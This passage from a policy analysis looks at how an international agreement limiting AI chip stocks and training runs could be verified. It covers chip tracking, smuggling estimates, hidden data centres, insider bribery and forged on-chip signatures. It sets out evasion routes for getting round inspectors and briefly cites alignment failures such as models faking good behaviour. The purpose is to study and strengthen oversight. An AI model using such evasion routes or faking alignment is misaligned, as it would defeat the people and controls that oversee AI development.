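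*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students. It used the original specification, five coding systems and three programming languages. The 48 versions that passed the 200 entry tests were then run on a million inputs. At least two versions failed together on 429 of those inputs, compared with 115 predicted if the versions failed independently. Many versions made the same geometrical error, using the wrong kind of circle to enclose three points, and this error appeared in all three languages.

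Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three. Part of that drop came from two better programs outvoting one very bad one, which accounted for more than half of all the single-version failures. Voting could not remove the errors that versions shared, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered many more problems than the first study. Twelve AI models wrote solutions to 224 programming problems. Voting among five solutions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44 percent of the gain that independence would have allowed. With five solutions from the same model, the share was only 24 percent. Using different models helped more than changing the programming language, and rewording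 the request made hardly any difference. Failures also coincided more on extreme inputs, where an independent check would be most useful.

These ratios don't transfer to chip registers, which are very different from short computer programs. The mechanism probably does transfer, because some sites, countries and kinds of computing will be hard for any inspector to check. The studies also suggest judging whether two controls are really different by whether they could share mistakes. Two programs written in different languages looked diverse but often contained the same mistake, and two inspection teams could have the same problem if both rely on an operator's own records.

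### Why an adaptive evader breaks the model

Knight and Leveson chose their inputs at random, and two or more programs failed together on 0.13 percent of them. That is a fair measure of the risk if nobody is picking inputs to cause failures. An attacker who knew the 1,255 inputs that caused joint failures could use only those and cause a joint failure every time. The beta-factor model has the same limitation, because β and q are averages over failures that nobody causes deliberately.

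An adaptive evader who gets one attempt will take the route with the best chance of success. The figure that matters is therefore the highest success chance among the routes:

P(evader succeeds) = the largest of s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on

Each s is the chance of success on one route. Suppose an evader has a 30 percent chance of training a prohibited model on undeclared chips and a 20 percent chance of hiding the run on declared ones. Governments then add a stock ceiling low enough to cut the second figure to 5 percent. The ceiling adds nothing against an evader who knows these odds, because it doesn't affect the best route, undeclared chips, which still succeeds 30 percent of the time. If evaders instead picked a route by tossing a coin, the ceiling would cut their average success rate from 25 to 17.5 percent.

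Suppose instead that governments spend the money on finding undeclared chips and cut the evader's chance of success by that route from 30 to 10 percent. The evader then switches to declared chips, where the chance is 20 percent, so the 20-point improvement lowers the evader's best chance by only 10 points. The strict ceiling becomes useful only after this change. It cuts the chance with declared chips to 5 percent, which brings the evader's best chance down to 10 percent. The value of each control therefore depends on which others are already in place.

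The joint failure rate is also the wrong measure when an evader has to beat only one control, as on most of the five routes. If each of two controls guards its own route and fails 20 percent of the time, an evader who picks one route succeeds 20 percent of the time. An evader who could try both routes, with no penalty for failing on the first, would succeed 36 percent of the time if the failures are independent.

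Dependence still matters to an evader, who can exploit a common cause to defeat both controls. Bribing an official who oversees both may account for very few past failures because people had easier ways to cheat. Once governments close those easier ways, evaders have more reason to try the bribe, and the share of failures with a common cause would rise even if the official were no easier to bribe than before. A low β in past records would therefore be weak evidence that two controls will stay independent.

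The largest-chance rule is a simplification because it assumes an evader knows the odds, and in practice evaders have to guess. Inspectors can make guessing harder by keeping some methods secret and varying their visits. Ghanem similarly recommends that software testers keep their test cases confidential and change them regularly, because an adversary who learns the cases can prepare for them. A state can prepare more than most adversaries because it can rehearse against the treaty's rules with its own engineers. The rule also leaves out deterrence. An evader may not try at all if even the best route looks unlikely to succeed and the penalty for getting caught is severe.

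Some failures happen without anyone trying to evade the controls. A company might miscount its training compute, or a clerk might lose a shipment record. The ordinary methods are suitable for these failures. Ee and colleagues suggest using several kinds of analysis for AI risks for much the same reason, since a catalogue of attackers' methods helps only against deliberate attacks.

### Charting dependence without numbers

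Because the probabilities are unknown, some researchers chart which failures are connected without saying how strongly. Dung and Mai (2025) do this in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* for alignment techniques, methods of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. They begin with ten techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time. The chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if they always coincide.

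Dung and Mai then give a table with seven real techniques as rows and seven conditions that might defeat them as columns. Each cell shows whether the technique is vulnerable to the condition, not vulnerable, or unclear. The extract below covers three of the techniques. In human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training reinforces the ones they like. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty.

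| Technique | Model learns early to fake good behaviour | Harmful training on a narrow task spreads to other behaviour | Lessons of alignment training carry over in dangerous ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Debate | Not vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Representation engineering | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable | Vulnerable |

Each column shows which techniques one condition could defeat together, and comparing rows shows which techniques complement each other. Debate and representation engineering cover each other's weak points in the first two columns. The condition in the third column defeats all three techniques shown here, and all but one in the full table. Dung and Mai find that the cheap techniques already in use share almost all their weaknesses.

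They conclude that research should often favour a technique with unusual weaknesses over one that fails less often but fails alongside the others. For example, if one control fails 20 percent of the time, adding an independent control that fails 30 percent of the time reduces joint failure to 6 percent. Adding one that fails only 10 percent of the time, but only when the first does too, reduces it to 10 percent.

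The same layout would work for a stock ceiling and a run cap, with columns such as bribery, lost chip records, better training methods and withdrawal. However, it shows common causes better than cascades, because it has no place to record that one control's failure leads to another's.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, charts cascades directly. Barnett, who helped draft the agreement by Scher and colleagues, asks how governments could lose the ability to enforce something like it. He lists 15 developments, such as losing track of existing chips or states refusing inspection, as both the rows and the columns of a table. A C in a cell means the row's development may cause the column's, and an E means it makes the effects of the column's development worse. He also marks how hard each development would be to reverse.

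For example, if governments cannot track existing chips, better training methods do more harm because there are more unmonitored chips to use them on. A factor whose row has entries in several columns is a possible common cause, so the matrix covers both kinds of link. The matrix also contains loops, such as the one between untracked chips and a refusal to accept inspection, where each worsens the effects of the other. Barnett rates the refusal as reversible and the loss of tracking as difficult to reverse, which suggests that a brief diplomatic breakdown could do lasting damage.

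Neither chart contains probabilities, so counting the marks can mislead. One pair of controls might share five weaknesses that each cause both to fail one time in a thousand, while another pair shares a single weakness that causes both to fail one time in ten. The first pair would have more marks, but its shared weaknesses would cause a joint failure at most 0.5 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for the second. Barnett's letters also don't distinguish weak influences from strong ones, and they link developments only two at a time, so the matrix would not show a failure that requires three developments together.

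The entries are also judgements. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and in one case it is inconsistent. They write that a technique called iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but their table marks it as safe from both. An analyst can also leave out a column, as the planners at Fukushima in effect did with the tsunami, and an adaptive evader has every reason to look for what was left out.

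## Chip tracking as a shared weak point

Both controls depend on inspectors knowing where the chips are. To enforce a limit on chip stocks, inspectors add up the chips on each owner's register and compare the total with the limit. Suppose a state with a limit of 100,000 H100-equivalents declares 95,000 and keeps another 20,000 in an undeclared building. Inspectors would conclude that it is 5,000 under the limit when it is actually 15,000 over.

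Inspectors use the same list to enforce the run cap. Scher and Thiergart have them locate the chips, exclude sites too small for a large run, and then check what the remaining sites are computing. The secret building is not on the list, so even a perfect check of the 95,000 declared chips would miss it. Its 20,000 chips, at 40 percent utilization, could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a day and a half.

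This is the cascade on route A. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if inspectors have no other way to find hidden sites, "the regime monitors only the compute that actors choose to show".

### Following chips from the factory

Tracking would begin at the factories because there are so few. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins an AI chip to its memory. Only three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make that memory, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could compare the number of chips leaving TSMC with the amount of memory delivered to it, so a factory that under-reported its output would also need a memory supplier to lie.

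Inspectors would then record each chip as it passed through testing, packaging and installation at a monitored site. Governments would refuse transfers to anywhere else by default and halt production at any factory they could not monitor. Evading these controls with a secret factory is unrealistic today because the plants needed to make frontier chips are too large and complex to hide.

After chips are installed, inspectors have to confirm that they stay where they are. Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to do this. Inspectors could immediately start visiting, counting the chips and putting up security cameras. Alternatively, each chip could prove its rough location by answering messages from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be less than 150 kilometres from the server. This works only if nobody can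 forge the reply.

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because the chip supply chain is narrow and the data centres may be hard to find. Developers are also getting better at training one model across many sites, so a search for large buildings would miss more over time.

Chips bought before an agreement are harder to track because nobody recorded their movements from the start. Many have passed through a server maker, a distributor and perhaps a second owner. Barnett points out that smuggled chips may have no formal records, which hides them from both financial investigators and inspectors. Governments that expect a ban might stockpile chips before it begins, and some will not want to reveal chips at military sites. Even an honest government would have to convince its rivals that it had no hidden chips. Barnett considers new production considerably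 easier to track than chips already sold.

### Who owns the world's chips

The best public data on existing chips comes from Epoch AI. Koopmanschap and Barten use it to report that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips have an identifiable owner. Both numbers are almost certainly H100-equivalents rather than individual chips, because Epoch AI's figures in that unit add up to the same 15.7 million. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, or 14.3 million of the 20.2 million. Its *Methodology* puts the developer xAI at about 550,000 and CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing, at about 852,000.

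The number of physical chips is lower than 20.2 million because newer models count as more than one H100 each. The chips the calculation counts as "traced" belong to only seven American companies, which would be the easiest owners for an inspector to find.

Of the remaining 4.5 million, Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, both smaller known companies and unknown ones. They expect that investigators could trace much of this too, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. That figure is a judgement rather than a count, and a cluster that size would require one owner to have collected nearly every missing chip.

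Knowing who owns a chip is also different from knowing where it is. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks ownership, which it infers mostly from company revenues and analysts' estimates. Finding the buildings that house the chips is much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten report that a separate Epoch AI project, using permits, company documents and satellite images, had found the sites of only 15 percent of the total. That project looked only for large sites, so a determined search would find more.

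The ownership figures also leave out Nvidia's own inventory, worth $21 billion at the end of 2025. They count chips as delivered once they reach a server maker, which may be weeks or months before anyone switches them on. A treaty register would need to cover chips in storage and in transit as well as those in data centres. The total is already out of date because shipments are growing fast. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024.

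### What a 1 percent error could hide

A 1 percent error in an inventory of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents would amount to about 200,000 chips. With the same illustrative values as before (10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each chip and 40 percent use), those chips would do 8 × 10¹⁹ useful operations per second. They could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks. Training on 8-bit numbers would halve that to about one week.

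The earlier formula for a stock ceiling also gives how accurate a register would need to be. The table shows how many missing chips could complete a run within a year.

| Size of run | Missing chips needed | Share of 20.2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 79 | 0.0004 percent |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 790 | 0.004 percent |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 7,900 | 0.04 percent |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 79,000 | 0.4 percent |

Inspectors could rule out a run of 10²⁴ FLOP by counting alone only if they missed no more than about four chips in every million. Public estimates are far less precise. CoreWeave is a listed company that publishes a good deal about its hardware, yet Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence interval for its chip stock runs from 811,000 to 866,000 H100-equivalents. The difference of 55,000 would be enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under eight weeks. Inspectors with serial numbers and access to the buildings could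 count far more accurately than outside analysts.

Even the choice of unit could cause an error of this size. Epoch AI compares chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers where it can, while the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues uses 16-bit speed. A chip that is relatively fast at one and slow at the other counts differently under each. An owner could exploit the difference if the register used one definition and the ceiling another.

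An error in the count does not prove that a hidden cluster exists. Some of the missing chips will have broken, some will be in a warehouse, and some will exist only because a clerk mistyped an entry. The rest may belong to hundreds of owners who could never combine them. The 1 percent figure measures what inspectors could not rule out from the register, not what an evader is likely to have.

### How many chips smugglers have diverted

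The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and smugglers have tested how well chips can be tracked after sale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about 3 percent of the world's stock. The 90 percent confidence interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI reached this figure by two methods. In the first, it added up the chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Two cases account for most of the total. American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware through a front company. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia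 found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations.

The least certain step in Epoch AI's estimate of chip smuggling is the adjustment for undetected cases. Epoch AI assumes that investigators have detected about a quarter of all smuggling, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The estimated total would be much larger if the detection rate were 10 percent and much smaller if it were 80 percent.

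The second method started with vendors inside China and multiplied their number by the volume each one handles. The idea comes from the American think tank CNAS (2025), which found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The stock in those listings implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

Epoch AI converted its own estimates and two earlier ones into H100-equivalents, with 90 percent intervals in brackets:

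| Source | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| ChinaTalk | Based on CNAS | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed much of the CNAS method for its vendor estimate. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), written for the Georgetown research centre CSET, cites an estimate of more than 450,000 chips over the two years. That is close to Epoch AI's figure of 466,000 physical chips and may be the same estimate.

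Customs records provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with large-scale smuggling, although mismatched trade figures can have causes other than smuggling.

On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believes smugglers are moving computers that contain the company's chips. *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (PBS News, 2026) reports that Huang stressed that the supply chain is very complicated, because Nvidia sells chips to computer companies that then build them into machines. He also maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny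 over AI and national security*). He gave no new estimate of how many chips are smuggled, but his testimony supports Epoch AI's view that most diverted chips leave through server makers and smaller Asian cloud companies. A treaty register would have to cover this stretch between factory and installation.

The smuggling figures are better evidence of how many existing chips a treaty's new register could miss on its first day than of how many would escape once it was working. The smuggled chips are missing from American records, but Chinese authorities could probably find many of them if they wanted to, since selling them is legal inside China. If China joined an agreement, Beijing would be responsible for declaring them. Export controls also rely on companies to check their customers, with nothing like the inspections in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

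The gap could be large on that first day. Epoch AI assumes that none of the chips smuggled to China came from the biggest buyers' orders. If so, the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are about a fifth of the 3.36 million that went to other owners. All of them working together could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under five days, though they are spread among many buyers.

### American chip-location bills

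Congress has been considering the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, which would require exported AI chips to carry or come with some means of showing whether anyone has diverted them. *Tech* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported in July that senators were expected to add it to the annual defence bill along with two other chip bills. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, wrote on 18 November that negotiators were still working on it and that the final text was due in December.

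The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's own staff had told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

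How much the law would help depends on which method the Commerce Department chose. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would accept periodic audits, certificates from an American company in control of the chips, or signal-based location checks, and would let the department approve other methods. Rehman, a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, notes that the March 2026 version still treats audits as only one option. She rightly objects that periodic audits could be announced in advance, so an owner could move chips before the auditors arrived. An owner could also borrow chips for the day of a count, unless the auditors checked serial numbers.

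The bill's March text would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement, which would apply to chips when they are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. It would not cover chips that stay in the United States, where much of the world's stock is, or most chips already abroad until they changed hands. The bill is meant to curb smuggling rather than to register the world's chips, but if it passed, it would show whether location checks work on large numbers of chips.

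Location checks can't deal with remote use. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cites reports of Chinese developers working over the internet on American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Those chips are where the records show them. Under an agreement, the stock count would be correct and inspectors would still have a site to check, so this kind of evasion would not defeat both controls at once.

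### Finding a site that is not on the register

A chip missing from the register would not automatically escape both controls if inspectors had other ways to find hidden sites. The draft by Scher and colleagues would combine supply-chain records with intelligence work, power monitoring, whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious sites. By Koopmanschap and Barten's tally, the proposals by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Aguirre include no method for detecting hidden sites, so the register would be a single point of failure under those plans.

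How well a physical search works depends mostly on the size of the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. Below that size, the outward signs of a data centre are no longer distinctive.

| H100-equivalents at the site | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Other places that look similar |
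|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual on a building this small | 335 to 1,325 known data centres, plus cryptocurrency mines and heavy industry |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and supermarkets | Thousands of data centres and many other businesses |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | Millions of commercial buildings in the United States alone |

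There is little evidence for the 10-megawatt limit, which comes from a single analysis by Joshua Clymer. He built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones, but there were only four of those (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). The sample included no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so it does not show where in that range detection begins to fail. The detection rate also does not measure how many ordinary buildings the program wrongly flags, and a useful search must keep that number low. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on one study and that intelligence agencies may do better.

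The owners in that sample may not have been trying to hide. An evader could put a data centre underground or inside a factory that already has large cooling equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that one could also be put underwater. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but do not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000.

Electricity records could reveal a site that looks normal from above, because AI chips draw a steady load day and night while most businesses use less at night. But cryptocurrency mines, refrigerated warehouses and smelters also draw steady loads, and the United States has 137 identified cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts. An evader with its own generators would not appear in a utility's records.

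### How much of the weakness the controls share

A ceiling on the world's total chip stock would by itself reduce the number of chips that can go missing, if governments enforce it at the factories. If the register always misses 1 percent, a world stock of 2 million H100-equivalents instead of 20.2 million would mean about 20,000 missing chips instead of 200,000. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on those chips would then take nearly five months instead of two weeks. A national ceiling that inspectors enforce only by reading the register would not provide this protection, because a state could hold its full allowance and hide additional chips.

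A ceiling would also do little about chips that are already missing. Governments would have to reduce the world total by dismantling declared chips, since those are the ones they could find. If 200,000 chips were hidden and governments cut the total from 20 million to 2 million, the hidden share would rise from 1 to 10 percent. Scarcity may also make smuggling more profitable. After Washington began requiring licences for Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, the Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips within about three months.

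A ceiling enforced at the factories can reduce the damage from a bad register, but it does not make the two controls more independent.

Searches for hidden sites reduce the dependence, but how much depends on how long the prohibited run takes. Suppose, for illustration, that a search has a 50 percent chance each year of finding a hidden site with 10,000 chips and a 10 percent chance of finding one with 1,000.

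| Hidden chips | Chance of discovery during a run of 10²⁴ FLOP | Chance of discovery during a run of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.5 percent (3 days) | 42 percent (290 days) |
| 1,000 | 0.8 percent (29 days) | 57 percent (8 years) |

If the register has a 30 percent chance of missing the larger site, the search cuts the chance of an undiscovered 10²⁶ run from 30 to about 17 percent. The search makes almost no difference for a 10²⁴ run, because inspectors would have to find the site before training began, perhaps while the owner was building it or collecting chips. The protection is therefore much weaker for the low caps that Scher and colleagues favour. These figures assume that governments could stop a run as soon as they found it.

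The made-up rates also leave out a dependence between the search and the register. A state that keeps inspectors away from its records will probably keep their aircraft out too, and its power companies are unlikely to share their customers' bills. Satellites need nobody's permission, so they are the physical method least likely to fail in the same countries as the register.

Purchase records also vary in how independent they are of the chip register. Chip sales records are poor evidence against an evader who has bought smuggled chips, because the register would use the same records. Sales records for other equipment are more independent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that a data centre needs many specialised components besides chips. Suppliers may remember a customer who ordered these components for a building with no declared computers. Prosecutors in the Supermicro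 case noticed a similar mismatch, alleging that the front company had far too little space for the servers it was buying. An evader could divide these purchases among several companies, but each company would create more paperwork.

Informants can expose a violation even if nobody has counted the chips and the building can't be seen. In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report illegal exports, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Warner's office. A site with 100 chips may need only a handful of staff, so few people could report it. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that an evader who spread training across thousands of consumer computers would probably need many accomplices. Splitting up the hardware may hide it from satellites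 while increasing the number of people who know about it.

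## Insiders, inspectors and security hardware that serve both controls

Governments have to rely on clerks, engineers, inspectors and security devices for most of what they know about another country's chips. Some of the people who could report a hidden data centre helped to hide it. This reliance matters most where the limit on chip stocks and the cap on training runs depend on the same person or device, because one failure could then undermine both.

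### Who checks what

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues makes one technical body responsible for inspections under all its rules. The table covers a similar arrangement with an added ceiling on chip stocks, and lists who or what would check compliance.

| Person, body or device | Work for the stock ceiling | Work for the run cap | Serves both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register staff | Add up each owner's chips | Supply the list of sites to check | Yes |
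| Inspectors at declared sites | Count chips and read serial numbers | Check what the chips are computing | Yes |
| Data-centre employees | Report deliveries and removals | Keep records of the work done | Yes |
| Cameras and seals | Show that chips stay in place | Show that nobody tampers with monitoring devices | Yes |
| Secret key inside a chip | Vouches for the chip's location | Vouches for its record of work | Yes, if one key does both |
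| Network taps and power meters | Almost none, because they watch only known chips | Compare actual work with declared work | No |
| Computers that rerun declared work | None | Check that the results match | No |
| Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies | Reveal hidden chips | Reveal hidden runs | Yes |
| The technical body | Rules on excess chips | Rules on excess training | Yes |

Sharing a part between the two controls does the most harm when neither can work without it, as with the register. But a whistleblower who knows about both chips and training adds a chance of catching a cheat, and neither control becomes weaker if that person stays silent.

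Site inspectors are a harder case. Using one team to count the chips and check the workloads saves money and exposes fewer of the host's secrets to foreigners. But a compromised team could approve both a false chip count and a false workload report on the same visit.

### A bribed employee, a company and a state

A bribed employee can falsify only what they handle. A company's managers can give orders to both the delivery clerk and the data-centre engineer, so splitting the work between those two doesn't protect against managers. A government can also direct customs officers and power companies, and punish people who talk. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* plans for the worst case, in which a government colludes with all of its domestic companies.

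As an invented example, suppose that without insiders the register fails 20 percent of the time and workload verification fails 10 percent of the time. If they fail independently, both fail 2 percent of the time. Suppose also that each kind of insider problem has a 5 percent chance of occurring. In the last two rows, 40 people have to keep the secret, and the plan fails if any of them exposes it.

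| Insider problem | Chance that both controls fail | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 percent | 0.2 × 0.1 |
| One employee handles both controls and takes a bribe | 6.9 percent | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02 |
| Two employees handle one control each, and each may take a separate bribe | 3.5 percent | 0.24 × 0.145 |
| A company directs both employees; each accomplice has a 1 percent chance of exposing the plan | 5.2 percent | 0.05 × 0.67 + 0.95 × 0.02 |
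| A state directs them; fear and vetting cut that chance to 0.1 percent | 6.7 percent | 0.05 × 0.96 + 0.95 × 0.02 |

Having different people oversee the chip register and the training cap halves the chance that both controls fail together when the danger is bribery. It does almost nothing against a state, because one government controls both people and can keep their accomplices quiet. A bribe can also do damage without defeating both controls, since an evader with undeclared chips needs to bribe only the clerk who keeps the register.

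The cause of one failure also affects how far inspectors should trust the other control. If a clerk made a false entry for money to hide a rack of chips, the workload records at other sites are probably still sound, but if the government ordered the false entry, inspectors should suspect every record it supplied. They may not know which happened because, as Cankaya points out, a technical mismatch does not show whether the cause was fraud or malfunction.

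### Six layers of verification

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND and four colleagues make the most detailed case that inspectors need not depend on one person or device. They argue that states could eventually build six "largely independent" layers of verification. Each layer is a set of similar methods that, if complete, could check compliance without the other five.

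A complete verification layer has to establish that declared work happened, that it followed the rules, that known chips did nothing else, and that nobody has a large hidden stock of chips. Baker and colleagues note that a cap on chip ownership requires only the owners' declarations and a search for hidden chips. A cap on training runs requires that search as well as the checks on known chips.

| Layer | How it works | Stock ceiling | Run cap | Main caveat |
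|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip features | Chips run only approved system software and sign records of their work | Partly, if chips lock themselves when used at hidden sites | Yes | Today's chips are probably not secure enough, and owners might have to replace them |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips and compare it with declared work | Only with added tracing or locks | Yes | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment next to the chips |
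| Analog sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals, while trusted computers rerun samples of the work | Only with added tracing or locks | Yes | Estimates are imprecise, and nobody has fully solved how to detect faked work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations through protected channels | Yes | Yes | Success depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
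| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Yes | Yes | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | States use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Yes | Yes | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The three layers that rely on people could start soon. Baker and colleagues expect that evaders could get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Network taps also reveal little if the traffic is encrypted and the owner keeps the key.

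The layers are meant for large operations, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of advanced chips running for several months. Under the assumptions used earlier, even 2,000 chips running for two months would perform about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the run cap in the draft by Scher and colleagues. A run just above that cap could therefore be too small for some of these methods to catch reliably.

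"Largely independent" is a judgement about designs, based on published research and 18 expert interviews, because most of the technical layers do not exist yet. It seems too optimistic for the stock ceiling. Taps and sensors cannot detect a hidden site, so the layers that use them also depend on another method, such as tracing chips from the factory or locking servers against unapproved use. Baker and colleagues describe chip locks as only partly redundant, since someone must first find the factories and perhaps the older clusters. A failure of chip tracking could therefore weaken all three technical layers at once.

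The other three layers depend largely on what people reveal, and the same government can both frighten whistleblowers and coach interviewees. Intelligence agencies are more independent because they can intercept messages or break into computers without anyone's cooperation. For hidden chips, then, the six layers mostly depend on two things, tracing hardware and learning secrets from the people involved. The layers are more varied for checking work on declared chips.

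### One key behind two reports

A chip can identify itself to inspectors with a digital signature. The manufacturer stores a secret number, called a private key, inside the chip. The chip uses this key to sign messages, and inspectors check each signature with a matching public number. A valid signature shows only that the sender had the key, so the message could still be false or come from something other than the chip.

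Both controls could depend on cryptographic signatures made by the chips. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key a chip uses to report its location could fake that location. In the on-chip layer, chips would also sign certificates recording what they had computed. If designers used one key for both purposes, anyone who copied it could fake both the location reports and the certificates.

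Suppose a country is exactly at its ceiling and secretly receives 2,000 chips registered in a neighbouring country. Copied keys make the chips appear to still be there, doing permitted work. The country is 2,000 chips over its ceiling and could use them to finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about two weeks.

Each key covers only one chip, so the evader in this example would need 2,000 keys. But chips of the same model share a design, so a flaw that exposes one key may expose the others. Such flaws are common in security hardware. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 across Intel's and AMD's comparable security features. Owners usually cannot repair a flaw in the hardware itself, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

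Using separate keys for location and workloads would help only if the keys were stored in separate hardware. Physical inspections are a better backup for the ceiling on chip stocks than for the cap on training runs. An inspector who finds an empty rack knows that the location report was false, but can't easily tell by looking at a full rack whether it is simulating weather or training a model.

### Chip diversion in the courts

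People with legitimate access to chips have already had a financial incentive to break export controls. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner had pleaded guilty to illegally exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. The department also charged two other businessmen in the same investigation, but those charges were unproven at the time of the announcement.

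The $2.5 billion Supermicro case is much larger. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the company, including a co-founder. The indictment dates the start of the scheme to around October 2023, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). In October 2026 one of the three, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls, smuggle goods and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

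Sun's guilty plea covers Sun's own part and does not establish the guilt of the co-founder, who denies the charges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Scripps News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reports that an indictment unsealed in December 2026 accuses a Chinese electronics executive of conspiring to divert servers on behalf of Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company. That accusation is also unproven.

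Export controls include no cap on training runs, so these cases provide no direct evidence on whether the two limits would fail together. They do suggest that a scheme can be exposed too late to stop a training run. In the Supermicro case, charges came nearly two and a half years after the scheme allegedly began, while 10,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 290 days. Detection could be faster under a treaty than this gap suggests, because investigators may have known about the scheme well before they brought charges, and treaty inspectors would have powers that customs officers lack. On the other hand, court records leave out schemes that nobody discovered.

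### How many people can keep a secret

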